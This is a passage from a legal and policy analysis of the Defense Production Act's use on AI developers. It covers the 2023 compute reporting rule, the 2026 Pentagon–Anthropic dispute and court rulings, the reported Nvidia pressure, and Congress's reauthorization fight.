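| Cluster networking | Over 100 gigabits per second, in a single data center | Over 300 gigabits per second, with no single-site condition |

An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. The training thresholds are based on the total number of operations in a run, however long it takes. The cluster threshold is based on the machines' theoretical maximum number of operations per second. The law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) gives the cluster threshold as 100 exaflops.

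The networking test distinguishes a cluster that can train one large model from a building full of unrelated servers. Chips working on the same model must constantly exchange results, so a slow network leaves them idle. By dropping the single-site condition, Commerce would have covered a developer that spread one cluster over several neighboring buildings.

If each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of the leading AI chips of 2023, a cluster at the threshold needs 10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 100,000 chips. At full speed, the cluster would reach the general training threshold in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training runs fall well short of full speed. At 40 percent of full speed, the same run would take about 29 days.

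A developer with 20,000 of these chips, also running at 40 percent, would need about 145 days to reach the general threshold. It would have to report the model but not the cluster, which would be a fifth of the size that triggers a report. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one, presumably because a fairly small model trained on genetic or protein sequences could still help someone design a pathogen. A thousand chips at 40 percent would cross the biological threshold in about three days.

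In September 2024, Commerce estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the training threshold. The order was therefore aimed at the next generation of models, which is also why it covered plans as well as completed training.

### From one survey to a quarterly rule

The order gave Commerce 90 days to act. On January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public." Developers had agreed on categories of safety tests but did not yet have to follow a common standard, so companies' results might not have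 been comparable. The bureau treats survey answers as confidential business information.

The order called for information "on an ongoing basis," which one survey could not provide. On September 11, 2024, the bureau proposed that companies notify it every quarter of any training runs or clusters they planned for the following six months that exceeded the thresholds. A developer planning a large run for September, for example, would have had to give notice by April 15. The bureau would then have sent the developer questions on the subjects listed in the order. The developer would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer, and seven days to respond to requests for clarification.

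A company with nothing more to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing. The proposal would not have let Commerce delay or prohibit a run, even if a developer reported alarming test results.

The bureau invited comments until October 11. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, objected to using computing thresholds to trigger reporting. Computing power is a rough measure of danger. A developer that found a more efficient training method could build a more capable model without crossing the threshold, while a wasteful run that produced a mediocre model would still have to be reported. But officials can check the amount of computing before a model exists, and they cannot check its abilities until afterward.

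In its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, recommended a voluntary channel for reports from companies' employees and third parties. Under the requirements Commerce proposed, the department would have relied mainly on each company's account of its own tests, so a way for employees to contradict that account would have been useful.

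### Whether a survey power can support safety reporting

The legal dispute was over whether Congress had empowered the president to study industry or to do something closer to supervising AI developers. Commerce justified the proposed rule by pointing to military supply. Manufacturers already used AI in aircraft, missile launchers, satellites and cybersecurity software, and Commerce expected them to need dual-use foundation models to stay competitive. It argued that the government therefore had to know how many American companies could build the models, in case it needed to encourage more production.

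Commerce extended this reasoning to safety. The armed forces cannot rely on a model that behaves unpredictably or that an enemy can disable, so test results and security measures help show whether the defense industry can use it. The government also needed to know what hostile groups might do with the models in order to invest in defenses. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, partly supports the broad reading of the act, arguing that the DPA is not limited to military equipment and that its application to AI "can be substantial."

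Critics thought the administration had chosen the statute for convenience. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, noted that worries about "societal harms" such as algorithmic discrimination and job losses had driven the order, while the DPA is a Cold War law about national defense. This fairly describes the order as a whole, which covered many subjects, but it is a weaker objection to the reporting duties, which dealt mostly with weapons, cyberattacks and the theft of models.

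Buchanan's explanation strengthened the critics' case. Section 705 lets the president gather information to administer the DPA, but nothing in the DPA lets him decide whether a commercial product is safe enough for the public. If the government wanted the reports for that purpose, it was using an industrial survey to begin regulating a consumer technology. Commerce could reply that unreliable models are a problem for military buyers too, and that a company remained free to release a model regardless of what it reported.

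The critics could also argue that a study ends, whereas quarterly filings with follow-up questions amount to supervision. The wording of section 705 favors the government, because it lets the president "require such reports and the keeping of such records" and does not limit him to a single request. A single survey would also soon be out of date in an industry that changes within months. The proposal's list of questions was more vulnerable. It had to cover the order's subjects but "may not be limited to" them, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement to define an inquiry's scope in advance.

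A company challenging the rule would probably also have cited the major questions doctrine, under which courts require clear authorization from Congress before reading a statute to grant a power of vast economic or political significance. The expected cost of compliance was too low to support that argument. Commerce estimated that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the survey, which at $200 an hour comes to $1 million. The company would have needed to show that regular federal oversight of frontier AI had vast political significance even if compliance cost little.

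The government could most easily have defended the reports on clusters, since industrial surveys normally cover the location and capacity of important equipment. Requiring red-team results was harder to justify under section 705, especially when the developer had no plans to sell the model to the military. The order was revoked before a court ruled on either requirement.

### The revocation and what followed

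Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The Bureau of Industry and Security had not made its proposed rule final, so the quarterly reporting duty never took effect. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the proposal as never enacted in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The bureau does not appear to have formally withdrawn the proposal, but this makes little practical difference because a proposed rule is not binding and the order that called for this one has been revoked.

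As far as is publicly known, the government has not used section 705 on AI developers since. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gives the government a role in examining advanced models through voluntary arrangements. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order explicitly prohibits licensing or preclearance requirements. An earlier outline gave the government 90 days to assess a model before release, but the final order allows a shorter period.

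The 2026 order could give officials early access to a model, whereas the 2023 order gave them the developer's description of it. But developers can decline to take part without breaking any rule, while willfully ignoring a section 705 survey is a crime.

The revocation did not change section 705. A president who wanted mandatory reports again could sign a new order, and the bureau could probably send a survey quickly. In 2024 it took 88 days after the order was signed to send one. The bureau planned to run the quarterly reports under a paperwork approval it already held for industrial surveys. Without such an approval, federal law would protect companies from any penalty for not answering.

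## The Pentagon's threats to use the Defense Production Act on Anthropic and Nvidia

The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act (DPA) to collect information from AI developers. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it to make one of them, Anthropic, supply its model on the Pentagon's terms. In November, the Washington Post reported that Hegseth and his deputy had discussed using the DPA to influence who ran the chipmaker Nvidia. The Pentagon denies this. The government issued no DPA order to either company.

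### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts of what followed. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a Defense Department agreement worth up to $200 million. The department used special models called Claude Gov, under a usage policy with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. The policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

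In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He also offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

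Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. The most detailed account comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, and the government did not dispute it in court. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable," but said the department had other vendors, who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses." If Anthropic refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. Alternatively, the department might invoke the DPA, designate Anthropic essential to national security, and compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

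Press accounts that day described the DPA threat differently. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported a threat to use the software even if the company did not agree. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that the Pentagon threatened to force Anthropic to "tailor its model to the military's needs." Removing a contract clause and rebuilding a model are very different demands under the DPA, and there was no written order to show which Hegseth meant.

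The two threats also contradicted each other. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) pointed out the next day that a DPA order assumes the military cannot do without a company's technology, while a supply chain designation treats the technology as a danger. An official told Axios that "we need them and we need them now," which supports only the DPA threat.

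### The supply chain designation

Amodei announced on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Defense Department. He wrote that he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency to make them comply" if the company did not help during the phase-out. He named no statute, but the DPA would be the obvious one for making a company keep supplying a customer.

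A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do business with the company, even business unrelated to defense.

The formal designation, dated March 3, rested on two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10 dates from 2010, when Congress was worried about attacks on military computer systems through a globalized supply chain. Section 4713 of Title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The order that followed gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems and barred contractors from using them in department work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

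Both statutes are procurement powers, which govern what the government buys and what its contractors may use to serve it. The secretary can use them without a declared national emergency, a war or a shortage. Under section 3252, he must consult procurement officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notify congressional committees. Under section 4713, Hegseth also found an "urgent national security interest" that justified acting at once. That finding let him skip steps in a purchasing decision, but it did not activate any emergency powers. Neither statute lets the government take a model or force a company to sell one.

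A designation can still hurt a company more than a DPA order, under which the government would at least have to pay for what it ordered. Anthropic told the court that it stood to lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients, and billions of dollars of its total revenue for 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it.

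### Two courts, two results

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because the designation rested on two statutes.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, add functions maliciously or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, add functions maliciously, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
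| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27, 2026 | For the government, September 25, 2026 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March while the case continued, and in August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that section 3252 did not cover Anthropic or authorize Hegseth's ban on unrelated business. The department could still buy AI from other companies.

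Lin used the DPA threat as evidence against the government. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reasoned that officials who truly feared sabotage would not have proposed, days earlier, to treat the company as essential to national security. It also reasoned that Michael would not have emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say "I think we are very close here" about a contract. The evidence also weakened the technical case for the designation, since Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has it.

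The D.C. Circuit took the opposite view of much the same events. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a war. In September they upheld the designation 2–1.

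Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic had trained restrictions into Claude that stopped it from doing tasks government users requested, so the department could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage," according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026). The majority considered this training a form of manipulation, whatever the company's motive. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds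 safety restrictions into its products.

The courts split partly because the statutes are worded differently, but they also disagreed about why the government acted. The D.C. Circuit majority thought Anthropic's refusal of a contract term had caused the designation, and Amodei had in fact argued for AI safety for years without being punished. But Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his own announcement, and the department had granted Anthropic clearances and contracts while the restrictions were in place. Lin's explanation fits that evidence better.

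Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by early December 2026. Until it does so, the section 4713 designation stays in force despite Anthropic's victory in California. Neither court had to decide whether the DPA could have compelled Anthropic to supply Claude.

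### Demanding priority for Claude as it is sold

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that the answer depends on what the government demands. The mildest demand would be for faster service, with a rated order requiring Anthropic to process the Pentagon's requests to Claude before anyone else's. Rozenshtein calls this kind of priority the DPA's "workhorse" and notes that the government already uses it for software and computing services.

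The text of Title I clearly supports such an order. It would also support an order to keep selling if Anthropic decided to stop supplying the military altogether, because the president may require any capable company to accept a defense contract, and Anthropic had shown for two years that it was capable. The major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress, would not help the company much because the statute's language on priority is explicit. Selling a customer the same product sooner does not make a company express anything, so a First Amendment claim would also be weak unless the government had issued the order to punish criticism.

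But a priority order would not have given Hegseth what he wanted. It moves a customer's order ahead of others without changing the contract's other terms, so the Pentagon would have received Claude sooner but under the same two prohibitions.

### Demanding Claude without the usage limits

Hegseth probably had a different order in mind, for the same model without the two contractual limits. Rozenshtein thinks the legal dispute would depend on whether the model without those limits is the same product on different terms or a new product.

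The government would argue that the model is the same product without the usage policy clause. Facts that came out later in the lawsuit help this argument. The usage policy for military work is purely contractual, so removing the clause would not change the software. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing the policy and cannot see how the department uses the model.

Anthropic would answer that it sells permission to use Claude for certain purposes and has never sold anyone permission for the two uses in dispute. That permission would be a different product, even though the model is the same. The company could also cite its right to refuse a rated order from a buyer who will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment." The government might object that Anthropic's terms were not regularly established because it had already relaxed many of them for the military, although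 it had never changed the two limits at issue.

The Pentagon can rate its own contracts, but it would have needed the Commerce Department to override that right of refusal. Commerce would probably have agreed, since the president was publicly attacking the company.

The government could also use the allocation power, which lets the president distribute services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary for the national defense. Read literally, those conditions could include a ban on usage limits. The context makes that reading harder to support, because Congress was describing how to distribute goods and services. The Pentagon's dispute was also over permission to use Claude rather than a shortage of it.

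Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation language arguably favors the government. He quotes Charlie Bullock, another legal analyst of the DPA, who says neither side's argument is "a slam dunk." The government's chances look somewhat better than 50 percent if Commerce first removes the right of refusal, and worse if it does not.

Anthropic could make a stronger argument under the major questions doctrine here. It would argue that Congress, in a 1950 law about filling defense contracts, did not settle whether the military may use AI for autonomous killing or mass surveillance. The government would reply that the order concerned one company's contract and that the clause allowed only uses that other laws already permitted.

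Anthropic would have difficulty arguing that the order compelled it to speak, because usage limits regulate what a customer does and are not mainly a message. A retaliation claim would be more promising, but the outcome could depend on the court. Judge Lin held that statements do not lose First Amendment protection because they concern a contract negotiation. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that Anthropic's speech was protected but treated its refusal of the contract term as a separate and sufficient reason for the government's action. The same reasoning would protect most DPA orders that followed a failed negotiation from retaliation claims.

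### Demanding a retrained model

If Axios described the threat accurately, the Pentagon was considering an order to change Claude itself. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain requests, and removing those refusals would require new training.

This demand has the least support in Title I. The government can make a company accept contracts it is capable of performing, and some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, have read this to cover products the company does not ordinarily make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites, thinks the text does not go that far. If Congress had intended it, he writes, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law." Anthropic could also refuse an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed," unless Commerce directs otherwise.

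The government's best textual argument is that the DPA's definition of "services" includes the development of critical technology. It could describe retraining as a development service that Anthropic regularly performs. But Anthropic cannot patch a Claude model the way companies update ordinary software. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, it has to train a new model to replace the old one, which makes the result look much like a new product. The D.C. Circuit's ruling might even help Anthropic here. If training restrictions into Claude changes its design, as the majority held, then a Claude without them has a different design.

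Rozenshtein compares this demand with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which fills gaps in courts' procedures. A magistrate judge in New York refused one request because it sought "authority that Congress chose not to confer." The Pentagon would start from a stronger position because the DPA expressly authorizes the government to compel production. A court might still hesitate to make a company build something contrary to its product's purpose.

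The major questions argument is strongest against the demand for retraining. If the government can order one retraining, it can presumably order others, and could then use a law that does not mention software design to decide what commercial AI models will and will not do.

A First Amendment objection would also be more serious, though nobody knows how courts would treat it. If a developer's training choices are editorial decisions, like a newspaper's choice of what to print, an order to reverse them forces the developer to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some of platforms' algorithmic choices are protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends. The government could reply that a model inside a classified targeting system has no public audience, so nobody would mistake its answers for Anthropic's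 views.

Bullock expected a company facing any of these orders to obey under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, because willful refusal is a crime. That strategy is riskier for a retraining order, because a company that has trained and delivered an unrestricted model may never get the model back, whereas a court can quickly restore a deleted contract clause.

### Whether the Pentagon should have the power

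The Pentagon mainly argues that elected leaders and the officers who answer to them decide how the military fights, and that a vendor that reserves the right to forbid lawful operations takes part of that decision away from them. As an example, Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders proposed at a December 2025 meeting that the department call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. The department also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection.

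Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, made a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He objected that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system. This is a real problem, particularly if a model refuses an instruction during an operation. But Thayer also accepted that a company may criticize the government and "decline its business," and the DPA threat, if carried out, would have taken away the choice to decline.

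The Pentagon's argument is a good reason to buy from another vendor. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many others, and Rozenshtein noted reports that the other leading developers had accepted the department's terms for unclassified work. Only Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted them for classified work, which may be why losing Claude worried officials. Compulsion is easier to defend when the military needs something that only one supplier has, and the Pentagon never publicly tried to show that this was true of Claude.

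Critics worried about the effect on other companies. Henderson wrote that a contractor would now have to "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat." Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. Rozenshtein objects that Congress should decide what the military may do with AI. He also noted that Republicans had called Biden's reporting requirements "overreach," although requiring companies to report information is far milder than forcing them to supply products.

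### The report about Nvidia

Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia on November 12, 2026, after reports about his private life that also raised questions about foreign intelligence. Within days the board indicated that it had no plans to rehire him, but on November 23 it unanimously reversed itself. Two days later, the Washington Post reported that Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, had discussed the DPA as a way to press the board. The Post relied on three people familiar with the discussions, according to the Daily Beast's *Leak Reveals Pentagon Pete's Wild Plan to Reinstate Sex-Mad CEO* (2026).

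The Free Press Journal's *Pete Hegseth, Pentagon Officials Discussed Using Wartime Law To Pressure Nvidia Board* (2026) describes one account in which officials explored whether to divert more of Nvidia's manufacturing capacity to military work unless the board brought Huang back. An unnamed Pentagon official said the conversations never happened and that "no such proposal was made by the Secretary, Deputy Secretary, or Under Secretary."

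The Post could not establish whether the idea had reached Trump or Nvidia, and a person familiar with the board's thinking said the board did not see the talks as a threat. Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia* (2026) goes further than the other accounts, stating in its headline that officials put the idea to Trump. Even if the discussions took place, they may not have affected the outcome. Trump said he had spoken to the board himself, and Vice President JD Vance assured directors that the administration did not consider Huang a security risk.

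The DPA does not let the president choose a company's executives. Title I's priority and acceptance powers exclude employment contracts, so the government could not use them to make Nvidia accept an employment contract with Huang. The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* (2026) also reports that the law does not allow the president to make personnel changes at a private company.

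The threat could still work because an order could reduce Nvidia's profits. Suppose a chipmaker earns $20,000 on each accelerator it sells to commercial customers and $8,000 on each one it makes for a military project (these numbers are invented). If its factories are already full, a rated order for 100,000 military chips costs it 100,000 × $12,000, or $1.2 billion, in profit. The order also delays chips for cloud companies, and some of them may turn to a competitor. A director who doubts that the order is legal might still choose to rehire one man rather than risk these losses by challenging it.

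Rated orders would be expensive for the Pentagon because it would have to buy the chips with money from Congress. An allocation directive would cost the government much less, because one like the August 2026 directive on battery scrap could send Nvidia's chips to military contractors without the government buying any.

Either order would be vulnerable in court if its real purpose was to change the company's management. The president may prioritize contracts to promote the national defense, and officials reportedly considered Huang vital to that defense, but the chips would be no more useful to the military with him in charge. Bill Greenwalt, a DPA expert at the conservative think tank American Enterprise Institute, told the Post that the law does not support tying Nvidia up in government contracts. He thought export controls would be more effective. That seems right, since the government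 can already block Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips to some foreign customers.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the incoming chair of the Senate Banking Committee, called the reinstatement "reckless" and said Nvidia's executives and board "still owe Congress answers." The committee planned to question Huang in December. In Head Topics' *Pentagon Denies Plan to Use Korean War Law* (2026), Peter Harrell, a visiting scholar at Georgetown University, describes an administration less interested in writing regulations than in ordering particular companies to act.

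### How threats avoid scrutiny

When the government issues a formal order under the Defense Production Act (DPA), the company can contest it in writing, Congress can ask how officials used the power, and a judge can decide whether the order complies with the statute.

A threat to use the Act produces no published order, report or ruling. Baker observed that "the availability of potential authority" is sometimes enough to get results without invoking the law. Uncertainty about the law makes this easier. Hegseth's threat could work without a court ruling, as long as Anthropic thought a court might let him remove its usage limits.

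Companies that give in to a threat also lack the protection of section 707, which covers only compliance with an order. If Nvidia had delayed commercial customers' chips merely to satisfy the Pentagon, it would have had no order to cite when those customers sued.

Courts can sometimes review a threat directly. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private parties to punish or suppress speech, even through business relationships. Anthropic could use that rule because it had publicly criticized the government. A board pressured over its choice of chief executive would have a much harder time using it, because hiring an executive is not ordinarily speech.

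The public knows the details of the February meeting because Hegseth carried out his other threat, the designation. The resulting lawsuit put Heck's account of the meeting into the court record. If Anthropic had accepted Hegseth's terms by the deadline, the only evidence of the DPA threat would probably have been a few news stories based on unnamed sources, as with Nvidia.

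## The Defense Production Act's expiry date, its reports to Congress and the bill to narrow it

Congress's main control over the Defense Production Act (DPA) is the sunset clause. Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it, and the president cannot veto a failure to renew. Congress could also pass a bill narrowing Title I, but the president could veto it. Ending a declared national emergency would not stop the Pentagon from placing rated orders for chips or cloud capacity, because Title I does not require one.

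Congress has rarely used this advantage. The Congressional Research Service counts at least 53 reauthorizations since 1950 and only two lapses in the past 40 years, the first from October 1990 to August 1991. Most members want the act to remain available to the military, so a threat to let it expire is not very believable. But they can use each deadline to demand changes.

### A year of short extensions

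The last long extension of the Defense Production Act, which Congress attached to the annual defense bill in 2018, expired on September 30, 2025. Congress was then deadlocked over government funding, and the act lapsed until November, when the law that reopened the government renewed it through January 30, 2026. Congress later extended it to September 30, 2026, and then to December 11.

Temporary government funding also runs out on December 11. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) listed another short extension, possibly into January or March 2027, among the likely outcomes for the funding and the programs expiring with it. Congress could easily give the DPA a similar short extension.

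The House has tried to reauthorize the DPA for longer. In June 2026 Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, offered his DPA Modernization Act (H.R. 7688) as an amendment to the annual defense bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). During the floor debate in July, the House adopted a DPA reauthorization through 2031, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*. This was presumably Davidson's text or close to it.

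The House passed the defense bill by 216 to 212 on July 22. Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) records that the Senate had failed to take up its own version eight days earlier, when a 50 to 46 vote fell short of the 60 needed. The House also attached an unrelated bill on voter eligibility, which probably made a compromise harder.

Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that the defense bill was still unresolved on November 17, after Democrats had won both chambers in the midterm elections. Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, expected Congress to settle the bill together with defense spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Congress appears to have passed neither the bill nor another extension of the DPA by early December.

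A short extension would leave the decision to the new Congress in January. Elizabeth Warren will then chair the Senate Banking Committee, one of the two committees responsible for the DPA. She has already demanded answers about Nvidia's reinstatement of Jensen Huang, and she could make limits on the Pentagon's use of the act a condition of renewing it.

### What a lapse does to existing orders

During a lapse, officials cannot place new rated orders or issue new allocation orders under the DPA. Under section 717(c), however, expiry does not affect the carrying out of contracts and other obligations already made under the act. If a cloud company accepted a rated contract for 3,000 accelerators in November, it would still have to supply them after December 11.

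It is less clear whether the company would still have to serve that contract ahead of its other customers. The government would argue that the priority is one of the obligations section 717(c) preserves. A private customer that lost capacity could answer that the priority came from the expired section 101, not from the contract. Courts do not appear to have settled the point.

The company would probably keep filling the rated contract first. Section 707, which protects it from lawsuits by customers it displaces, never expires and applies even if a court later declares the order invalid. But the company could not place a new rated order with its chipmaker, so priority would no longer pass down to suppliers.

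An allocation directive has weaker protection than a contract if the act lapses. Commerce imposed the August 2026 directive on battery scrap and tungsten waste without the sellers' agreement, so a seller could argue that a lapse left it free to export again. The seller would still face penalties for earlier violations, because a general federal statute preserves liability incurred under a temporary law before it expires.

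The military can also use other laws if the DPA lapses. In January 1991, when the DPA had lapsed and war with Iraq was days away, President George H. W. Bush issued Executive Order 12742, which used separate military supply statutes to keep giving defense orders priority. Those statutes are less useful for civilian programs, which the DPA supports because it defines national defense more broadly.

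### Provisions that never expire

The sunset clause exempts four sections of the act:

- **Section 104** contains the limits on wage and price controls and on compelled work on chemical or biological weapons.
- **Section 707** protects companies that comply with orders.
- **Section 708** allows competitors to make voluntary agreements with the government's approval.
- **Section 721** governs the federal committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks.

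Section 708 is the most interesting of these for AI because companies sometimes want to cooperate in ways that antitrust law discourages. Suppose three frontier developers want to agree on how long to test a new model before releasing it. Each might fear that prosecutors or customers would call this a conspiracy to hold back a product. If the developers made the agreement under section 708 and kept to its terms, they would have a defense to civil and criminal antitrust cases. They would have to prove that they had met the conditions, and the defense would not cover anything they did in order to violate antitrust law.

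No national emergency is necessary, but the government and the companies must go through several steps:

1. The president finds that conditions exist that may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs. He can delegate the rest of the work to a Senate-confirmed official.
2. That official consults the attorney general and the chair of the Federal Trade Commission at least ten days before approaching any companies, and obtains the attorney general's approval.
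3. Companies and officials draft the agreement at meetings that a government representative chairs. The government must publish notice at least seven days ahead and keep a verbatim transcript. Outsiders may attend unless an exception for secret or confidential matters applies.
4. The official certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary and sends a copy to Congress. The attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably do, and publish that finding in the Federal Register.

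An agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency used such agreements during the Covid-19 pandemic to let makers and distributors of medical supplies share information. President Trump invoked section 708 for munitions makers in June 2026, during the war with Iran, and put the defense secretary in charge of the work. His memo cited fragile supply chains and production bottlenecks, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* reports that the effort took nine months to prepare. An agreement among AI developers might take as long, and several new models could come out in that time.

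No federal agency appears to have proposed a section 708 agreement for AI developers. An agreement to protect model weights from theft would fit the statute well, since a foreign military could use stolen weights. An agreement to pause training would be harder to justify as a way to "help provide for the national defense," though officials could argue that the pause would prevent an attack on critical infrastructure. A developer could decline to join either agreement.

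### What Congress learns about Title I

The Defense Production Act Committee writes the main report on Title I. Its members are the heads of the agencies that hold delegated DPA powers and the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers. Congress created the committee in 2009 to advise the president and report each year on every use of the act. According to the Congressional Research Service, no president appointed the executive director that the 2009 law required. In 2014 Congress dropped that requirement and limited the report to Title I.

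The report goes each year to the House Financial Services Committee and the Senate Banking Committee. It describes how agencies plan to use priorities and allocations in a crisis, and recommends improvements to their use, to legislation and to information sharing between agencies. It includes current copies of the priorities rules. The law does not require it to list individual orders.

The law also does not require the committee to publish the report. Some earlier reports have become public, but an AI company could not rely on them to learn how often agencies were rating contracts for computing capacity. Congress might not learn this from the report either. The Defense Department rates virtually all its eligible contracts, so even an accurate yearly total would show little about the few orders that mattered most to the AI industry.

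### What H.R. 7688 would change

Davidson introduced the bill in February 2026 with sponsors from both parties, and the House Financial Services Committee backed it 41–0. As of August, no senator had introduced a companion bill. The table lists the House bill's main changes to the government's powers over companies, based on the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

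| | Present law | H.R. 7688 |
|---|---|---|
| General test for using Title I | "Necessary or appropriate" to promote the national defense | "Necessary" to promote it |
| Controlling a material's general distribution in the civilian market | Two findings, on scarcity and on the government's need | The same findings, plus a declared national emergency, a natural disaster declared by the president or a public health emergency |
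| How long that control may last | No statutory limit | One year, plus up to 180 days if the president personally reports to Congress that the extension is essential |
| Maximum fine under Title I | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Civil suits against DPA actions | Ordinary federal courts | Only the D.C. Circuit |
| Expiry | December 11, 2026 | September 30, 2031 |

The bill puts the emergency condition in section 101(b), which applies only when the president controls the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The Pentagon could still place a rated order for Claude or for Nvidia's chips without an emergency, as it can now. The Congressional Research Service describes the condition much more broadly, as a limit on invoking Title I at all.

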